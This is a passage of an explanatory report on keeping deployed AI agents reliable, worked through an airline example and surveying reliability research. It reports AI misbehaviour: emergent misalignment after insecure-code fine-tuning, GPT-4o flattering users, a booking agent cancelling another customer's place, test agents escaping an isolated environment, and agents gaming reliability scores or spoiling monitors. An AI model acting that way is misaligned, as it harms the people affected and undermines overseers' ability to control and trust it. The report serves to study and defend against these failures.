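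Care and helpfulness also overlap, whereas refusing is the opposite of helping. An agent that looks up the right dose before changing it is both careful and helpful, so training for helpfulness need not remove the habit. The training methods differed too. DPO penalises moving away from the starting model, which in Plaut's second stage was the safety-trained one. This penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the first stage also had it and changed the models far more.

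One experiment could test several of these explanations together. Researchers would train the same safe agent on the same harmless data, with and without the penalty, and measure refusals and care after 50, 100 and 200 steps. Each time the number of steps doubles, early damage should grow about 16-fold if Springer and colleagues are right that the training path bends into the sensitive directions, or about fourfold if the data push straight into them.

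Plaut's result is mildly encouraging for the airline because its rules are mostly about care. But the evidence comes from one benchmark and four small models, so the airline should repeat its tests of both refusals and care after any fine-tuning.

### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the new task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when the researchers asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were malicious or dangerous, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The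 rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Three comparison models did not show similar behaviour: one trained on secure code, one trained to comply with harmful requests, and one trained on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The last comparison is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the apparent intention differed. The model trained on insecure code that users hadn't asked for seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip flaws into a user's code.

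The training data in a later experiment consisted of number sequences that a model had produced when instructed to be evil, with the instruction removed. The effect appeared again and was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. A company that tests a fine-tuned model only with ordinary questions could therefore miss the effect.

The effect also appears in base models, so safety training isn't its cause. Betley and colleagues review follow-up work suggesting that many harmful behaviours share internal features. One group found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. Others reduced the misalignment by suppressing such features. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarises a study in which broadly bad behaviour fitted the training data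 better than narrowly bad behaviour, which would explain why training favours the broad kind. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the effect.

The risk in ordinary fine-tuning is probably much lower than these rates. The eight questions were chosen to reveal the problem, and most of the datasets were artificial. In one follow-up study, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. A few wrongly denied refunds among the airline's old conversations should therefore do little harm. Training only on the conversations in which staff paid out least would be riskier, since many of those might show staff talking customers out of money they were owed.

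### The GPT-4o update

A developer's own update can change a model as much as a customer's fine-tuning. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users began rolling out on 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. It combined several changes, including a new reward for thumbs-up clicks and changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the flattery.

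The new version did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that the new reward used, so it was poorly suited to detecting problems caused by that reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were positive.

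By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong with GPT‑4o. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery and decided that problems with reliability, honesty or personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce small updates. These changes address the known failure, but they didn't stop mentions of goblins from later spreading through its models' answers.

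OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in such advice than in a reply to a recipe request. A test set that matched how people used ChatGPT in 2024 would have given these conversations too little weight in 2025, even if the model had stayed the same.

Updates now come so quickly that customers have little time to check them. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the new model as an upgrade, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) supports that. On a test of factual knowledge, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. But the model also produced roughly 10% to 30% more output. Better average results also don't show that it still follows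 each of the airline's rules.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

Answers can get worse even when the weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some short conversations to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the servers shared their load.
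- A faulty setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- A shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes lost the best one. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed its cause.

The routing error began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed the first fix on 4 September. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' reports conflicted because each bug affected different models and platforms at different rates. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same faulty server, so some users had consistently bad results while others noticed nothing. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

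Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second episode, in spring 2026, this time caused by the product built around the model.

| Change to Claude Code | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning after an hour's idleness | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
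| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation fell by 3% |

A company that tested the model directly through Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong. The clearing bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The instruction to write less passed weeks of testing, and engineers found the problem only when they ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time. Anthropic now tests every change to this prompt and releases risky changes gradually. Fortune (2026) reported that the company rejected any suggestion that it had not been open with users.

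Customers often learn much less than this. When a problem with GPT-6.1 Sol began on 27 October 2026, OpenAI's first notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), gave no cause and didn't specify whether the answers were worse or only slower.

### Checking a new version

The airline can't prevent most of these changes, but it can check for their effects. It should start by recording which model, prompt, tools and policy documents produced each conversation. Otherwise, it can't connect a rise in complaints to whatever changed.

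Regression tests repeat tasks that the agent used to handle correctly. The airline might choose 1,000 past requests that cover every rule, language and earlier incident. It would run them before each change it controls, and every night to catch the effects of changes it doesn't control. Running its full set of 300,000 tests every week would cost over €1.5 million a year, so it would run the full set only for major changes.

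A small test set can miss a slow decline. At a success rate of 95%, chance alone can make two runs of 1,000 tasks differ by about one percentage point. An update that lowers the true rate by 0.3 points will probably pass, and ten such updates lower it by 3 points. The airline should therefore compare each version with both the first one it approved and the last. A set of this size is also too small to measure failures as rare as 1 in 100,000. Its answer key goes out of date whenever the fare rules change.

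In a staged release, a small share of customers gets the new version first. Suppose the airline gives it 1% of requests for a week, or 700 in all, and the new version pays the wrong refund in 1 case out of 1,000, ten times the limit. The chance of seeing no wrong refund that week is

0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%.

A short trial can also end before the harm appears. Customers may give high ratings to an agent that promises them a refund, then find out a month later that no money is coming. The airline should follow the trial customers until their flights and refunds are settled, and widen the release more slowly for actions it can't undo.

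### Noticing a change in live use

Useful signals include complaints, repeat contacts, refund totals, handovers to staff and decisions that staff reverse. Each can miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose 2% of conversations normally lead to a complaint, and a fault like Anthropic's routing error doubles that rate for 0.8% of requests. Over 30 days the airline would expect 6,048 complaints instead of 6,000, but chance typically moves the total by about 77.

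The fault is obvious once someone counts complaints from the affected requests separately. There would be about 96 in the month instead of 48, and chance typically shifts the count by only 7. But only the developer can make that comparison, because the airline can't see which of the developer's servers answered a request.

An alarm that compares each week with the one before can miss gradual changes, because the worse level soon becomes the point of comparison. Keeping a running total of the excess over a fixed baseline works better. If misstated policies rise from 10 a day to 12, no single day looks unusual, but after 30 days there are 60 more than expected, and chance would typically account for about 17.

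Statistical alarms won't work for the rarest failures. At the highest rate the airline allows, the agent would show a passenger's details to somebody else about four times a year. If that rate doubled, staff could need years of data to be sure of the change, so they should investigate every case as it happens.

### Going back, and learning from failures

Rollback means restoring an earlier version. The airline can do this only if it has kept the old prompt, tools and documents, and if the developer still offers the old model. It should practise the procedure, because a rollback as slow as OpenAI's would take about a day, and the faulty version would handle about 10,000 requests in that time. When no earlier version is available, the airline can stop the agent from cancelling flights and send those requests to staff.

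Rollback works best when a fault appears suddenly. After a slow decline, there may be no obvious version to return to, and if a court ruling has changed the refund rules, the old version will be wrong too. A rare failure may go unnoticed until after several later updates that customers now depend on. Rolling back the software also doesn't reinstate a cancelled booking, so the airline has to find and compensate the affected passengers separately.

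An incident report should record what happened, who was affected, which version was running and why the checks missed it. Each report should lead to a new regression test. But people report only the failures they notice, and a slow decline has no single event to report. Rare failures also look isolated until someone compares reports. If twenty companies each see one wrong cancellation after the same model update, only the developer or a shared database is likely to reveal the connection, so the airline should send its reports to the developer too.

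Nobody knows how long a typical company's checks would take to detect a given fault, but developers could use past incidents to find out. After the spring 2026 episode, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes. The reviewer found the clearing bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had the full code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Developers could test monitoring in the same way by putting old faults back into a copy of the system, replaying past traffic through it, and publishing how many days each alarm took to go off. Faults that affect 0.8% of requests, or that grow slightly each week, would be the most useful to try.

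## Which research could make general-purpose AI more reliable

Researchers disagree about where further gains in reliability will come from. Some expect more capable models to solve most of the problem. Others want to train for reliability directly, prove limits on what a system can do, or learn to predict its behaviour from its internals. Still others expect models to keep failing and work on limiting the damage. These approaches partly depend on one another, but they rest on conflicting forecasts.

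### Waiting for more capable models

The most optimistic view is that reliability needs no separate effort, because models make fewer mistakes as their general capabilities improve. This should work best for errors caused by a lack of skill. In support of this view, GPT-5.5 completed far more of the τ-bench airline tasks on every run than GPT-5.2 had four months earlier, but overall reliability scores have risen more slowly than accuracy.

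Even if the view is right, the wait could be long. Suppose that each minute of human work in a task carries the same risk of failure, and that time horizons keep doubling every four months. To get from failing half of all ten-minute rebookings to failing 1 in 100,000, an agent's 50% horizon has to grow by a factor of

ln 2 ÷ (1/100,000) ≈ 69,000,

which takes about 16 doublings, or more than five years. By then the agent would complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly six working years. Both assumptions are shaky, and the available data suggest that very high success rates arrive later than a constant risk would imply.

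More capable agents can also fail in new ways. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount press reports about an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked a personal agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's places, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to undo the cancellation at once, but it couldn't. A weaker agent would probably never have discovered that it could cancel other people's places.

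Optimists can answer that a better model would infer that the user didn't want this. Lu and Bengio describe a case that partly supports them. A configuration error had connected several security tests to real systems. An older Claude model continued after identifying its target as probably real, while a newer one stopped. But newer models usually get different safety training as well, so the comparison doesn't show that capability made the difference. A developer could test whether it does by giving the same post-training to a series of increasingly capable base models and testing them all on a fixed set of everyday tasks. The optimists would have a strong case if inconsistent results and unauthorised actions both fell steadily towards zero.

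### Training for consistency and failure detection

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately, so it aims to raise p, the success rate on a task. Developers could instead reward the model only when all of k attempts succeed, which makes the target p^k. This changes which tasks get the most attention. With five attempts, raising p by one percentage point improves the target by about

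- 0.0005 points on a task that succeeds 10% of the time,
- 0.3 points on one that succeeds 50% of the time,
- 4 points on one that succeeds 95% of the time.

Training would therefore concentrate on making nearly dependable behaviour fully dependable, which is what the airline wants. It would barely help the model learn tasks it can't yet do, so developers would still need the ordinary reward for those.

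Failure detection can have its own target. If the agent loses (c − outcome)² points after each task, as in the Brier score, where c is its stated confidence, its average loss is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the agent loses least by reporting its true chance of success.

These targets address variable errors and unjustified confidence. The best evidence for them is that models have improved at the abilities developers specifically trained, and have sometimes got worse at those they neglected. Recovery training made models much better at stopping partway through harmful answers, whereas training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. Neither result concerns agents doing ordinary work, so this evidence is only a promising start.

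A model may also learn to score well on a reliability measure without becoming more reliable. For example, an agent can achieve an excellent record on the requests it handles by passing every difficult one to staff. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that training a model on a monitor's output can make that monitor less trustworthy. Developers can reduce the first risk by counting each handover against the agent's score, and the second by keeping some monitors and tests out of training.

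Researchers could test the approach by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with the ordinary reward and one with the added targets, then connecting both to booking systems chosen after training. If the second copy made fewer errors at every handover rate, its training would have taught it something more general than how to score well.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers calculate an airliner's failure rate from its parts, and nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose model. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to get comparable guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

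1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
2. A specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the airline, the world model would cover the booking database, the payment system and how customers might behave. The specification might be that no customer loses a flight without confirming the cancellation. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every sequence of events the world model allows, whatever the language model writes.

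The approach suits failures that people can define exactly. The best evidence for it comes from software, where the world model can be nearly complete because people wrote the rules. Critics doubt that it extends far beyond software. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not the physical world, and that adequate descriptions of things like human bodies are far out of reach.

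The objection has force because errors in the world model limit the whole guarantee:

chance of failure ≤ chance of failure if the world model is right + chance that it is wrong.

If the proof puts the first term at 1 in a million, but something the world model left out happens in 1 of every 1,000 requests, the airline can only rely on a figure of about 1 in 1,000.

One reply is that a world model can be crude as long as it allows for everything that could happen. The airline doesn't need to predict what customers will write if it assumes that they could write anything. It could still prove that no refund exceeds the amount paid, but not that the agent gives good advice. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists such simplified but sound descriptions among the options and acknowledges that they are hard to build.

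The largest public attempt, run by the British research funding agency ARIA, has since changed course. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper" AI that would check other agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. One strand was to use leading AI models to help experts describe complicated real-world systems and to train verifiable autonomous systems. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped choosing a team for that strand and had widened its work on mathematical tools to include checking software and hardware. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now centres on open-source tools that groups of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, names cybersecurity as the main application, and announces Dalrymple's move from leading the programme to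 advising it.

ARIA didn't present this as a concession to the critics, and capable models do make proofs easier to write, but the programme has moved towards the area where world models are easiest to get right. Where they are harder to get right, a convincing result would be a guarantee loose enough to test. For example, if a team proved that a warehouse robot drops fewer than 1 package in 10,000, it could have the robot handle a few hundred thousand packages and count the drops. If a series of such guarantees held up, people would have some reason to trust guarantees too strict to test.

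### Scientist AI

A gatekeeper could also use a world model that a neural network has learned from data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea under the name Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain its purpose by dividing agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. Scientist AI is meant to have a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

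The design works in three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data so that most statements become records of who said what. "This fare is refundable" becomes "the airline's website stated on 3 May that this fare is refundable".
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Another component, the Explainer, suggests facts that would account for the evidence, such as the fare really being refundable.
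3. When an agent proposes an action, a guardrail asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is with the action and without it. It blocks the action if the difference is too large.

The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. If cancelling a booking would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise from −11.5 to −6.9, a difference of 4.6. A guardrail with a threshold of 3 would block the cancellation.

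Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. A model with that kind of reward could gain by influencing the people it advises, and Bengio and colleagues want to remove the incentive. Their main theorem states that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, among all possible Predictors before training starts. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They also argue that C is small, because nothing in training rewards such coordination. They haven't measured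 either number, so the theorem shows what would have to be true for the chance to be low but doesn't yet give a failure rate.

For ordinary reliability, the theorem's missing numbers matter less than its scope, which excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a Predictor might misunderstand an unusual fare rule and let a wrong cancellation through, which is the kind of failure the airline worries about most. The guardrail's design also relies on the assumption that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which isn't true for a passenger stranded overnight.

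Better-calibrated predictions could still reduce such mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues argue separately that the training produces such predictions if given enough computing power. One worry is that most text outside mathematics and science records what people claimed, so the Predictor may get little training in judging what is true. They reply that the Explainer must always include a claim's truth among the possible reasons somebody made it, and that a single fact can explain many people's statements. They accept that experiments have to confirm this. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise every relevant hazard, so Dickson's objection to hand-built world models applies to learned ones too.

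Scientist AI has attracted funding, but Bengio and colleagues have so far specified only what the first stage must achieve, not a finished method for achieving it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia for training the main components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

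When the products exist, outsiders could test the Predictor and an ordinary leading model on the same log of real agent actions with known outcomes. To show an advantage, the Predictor would have to miss fewer harmful actions than the other model at the same false-alarm rate, including actions involving fares and tools that appeared after its training.

### Internals and character

Developers also cannot predict which new situations will break a trained behaviour. Interpretability researchers look for an answer in the network's internal workings. Other researchers use methods from psychology to study a model's character, meaning its stable pattern of behaviour across situations.

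Both have produced results in which something general about the model explained its behaviour in situations that its training hadn't covered. The "toxic persona" feature helps explain why training on insecure code affects unrelated answers. In character research, training on chats about ethical dilemmas greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour as an agent.

However, researchers mostly found these explanations afterwards. Character may also be less stable than it looks, since giving Claude Sonnet 4 another name made it misbehave more often. The 2026 Singapore Consensus finds it unclear whether looking inside models has practical advantages over simpler methods, and predicts that research on character will not provide very strong assurances.

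A method can be useful without providing strong assurance, though. Suppose the airline is considering 2,000 possible changes to its agent's tools, languages and tasks, of which 20 would make the agent break a rule, and it can test only 100. If it chose those 100 at random, it would find one of the 20 on average. A method that found ten would be very valuable, even though it missed the other ten.

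This suggests a contest between two teams, one that sees a model's internals and one that sees only its past answers. Before anyone runs the model on a list of new situations, both teams would rank them by how likely the model is to fail. If the first team repeatedly ranked them more accurately, on models and failures it hadn't studied before, that would show that interpretability is useful for reliability.

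### Living with unreliable models

The last approach combines containment, which limits what an agent can do, with resilience, which is the ability of companies and public institutions to notice a failure, absorb it and recover. This approach doesn't depend on understanding or improving the model, and it applies to every kind of failure, including those that nobody predicted.

In the gym booking case, if the booking system had checked whose place the agent was cancelling, the other customer would have kept their place whatever the model did. Engineers have known how to write such checks for decades.

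Containment can also fail, as in another case from Lu and Bengio. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment reached the public internet through flaws in a service they had permission to use. An OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised communication in late May but didn't recognise what it meant, and security monitoring prompted a wider investigation only on 19 July. These were unusual tests of agents' hacking skills, so they are weak evidence of how often an airline's limits would fail, but they show that the software around a model needs as much scrutiny as the model.

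Having society absorb an agent's failures can also be unfair, because some of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the agent, like the person who lost a place in the gym class. That is a good reason to make the businesses that deploy agents pay for the harm, but a weaker reason to neglect resilience, because every other approach also leaves some failures for somebody to deal with.

Lu and Bengio propose combining several kinds of control. A supervising model, ordinary software checks and an independent verifier would each assess an important action before the agent takes it. A separate monitor would receive copies of everything the agent does through a one-way channel, so the agent could not detect or interfere with the monitor. Companies and countries would also share records of failures in a common format, because no single one sees enough cases alone.

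Drills could show whether safeguards compensate for an unreliable model. An airline could plant faults in a copy of its system and record how long staff take to notice them, how many customers are affected, and how many get their bookings back. It could then repeat the drill with a worse model, without telling the staff. If harm to customers stayed low, the safeguards would be compensating for the model.

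### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

Funders choosing among these approaches can consult the Singapore Consensus. A planning committee of eight drafted the first edition from earlier research agendas, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025. The second edition went through several rounds of comments from a steering committee of 14 and the participants in a May 2026 meeting, who came from 13 countries. The contributors include staff of leading AI companies, government safety institutes and universities.

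The 2026 edition doesn't rank the approaches, and not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise them, but it identifies three needs as critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, making models with downloadable weights safer, and testing and controlling models that resist oversight. Failure under ordinary use isn't among them but is covered under AI agents in the economy, where the priorities include confining agents so that their mistakes don't spread, monitoring them, and building benchmarks that better reflect real-world reliability.

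| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Society's resilience | A subsection under control | One of four main areas |
| Guaranteed safety by design | Its own section | A short passage under verification |
| The science of measurement | Its own section | No separate section |
| AI agents | Covered in several places | Their own section and a companion report |
| Strong quantitative assurance for leading systems | Not possible with current methods | Not possible with current methods |

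The contributors gave resilience more prominence because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention wasn't enough. Their judgement on quantitative assurance is almost word for word the same in both editions, despite a year of rapid progress in AI. Dropping the section on measurement seems unfortunate, since nobody can tell which approach is working without precise and repeatable measurements.

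The document is good evidence of what a broad group of experts considers worth funding, but much weaker evidence of what will work. Committees tend to add topics more readily than they remove them. Bengio, who sat on both committees, also leads the work on Scientist AI, which both editions mention as a possible guardrail.

### Shared needs and conflicting forecasts

Most of the approaches need something that another one produces.

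| Approach | Failures it suits best | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Lack of skill | Limits on the damage until failures are rare enough |
| Training for reliability | Variable errors, unjustified confidence | Signals and tests that training hasn't spoiled |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Breaches of exactly stated rules | Capable models to write the proofs |
| Scientist AI | Actions with foreseeable harm | Software that enforces its warnings |
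| Internals and character | Failures in new situations | Records of real failures to check predictions against |
| Containment and resilience | Failures nobody predicted | Verified software to enforce the limits |

A funder who backed only one of them would therefore probably get less from it. Guaranteed safe AI and containment complement each other especially well, because the checks that limit an agent's authority are ordinary programs, which are the easiest things to verify.

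The two theories' forecasts are harder to reconcile. If models become more reliable as they become more capable, the gap between their ability to do a new task and their ability to do it safely should shrink with each generation. But if safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks, the gap will probably persist unless developers work on it directly.

Researchers also disagree about reinforcement learning. Training for reliability would use more of it, with better rewards, but Bengio and colleagues think unintended goals come partly from rewarding a model for what its outputs bring about, and partly from training it to imitate people. If they are right, training models more heavily for successful outcomes could produce agents that fail less often at their tasks but bend more rules to complete them. They would also have reason to distrust Anthropic's attempt to give Claude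 a good character, because their proposed Scientist AI is supposed to have no character that could go wrong.

There is little evidence on whether heavier training makes agents break more rules. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as the previous model. That would be surprising if each round of training increased rule-breaking, but one comparison between two models can't establish a trend. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing the rates of failed tasks and broken rules for every release, both measured in real use. If task failures kept falling while rule-breaking rose, Bengio's diagnosis would look much stronger.
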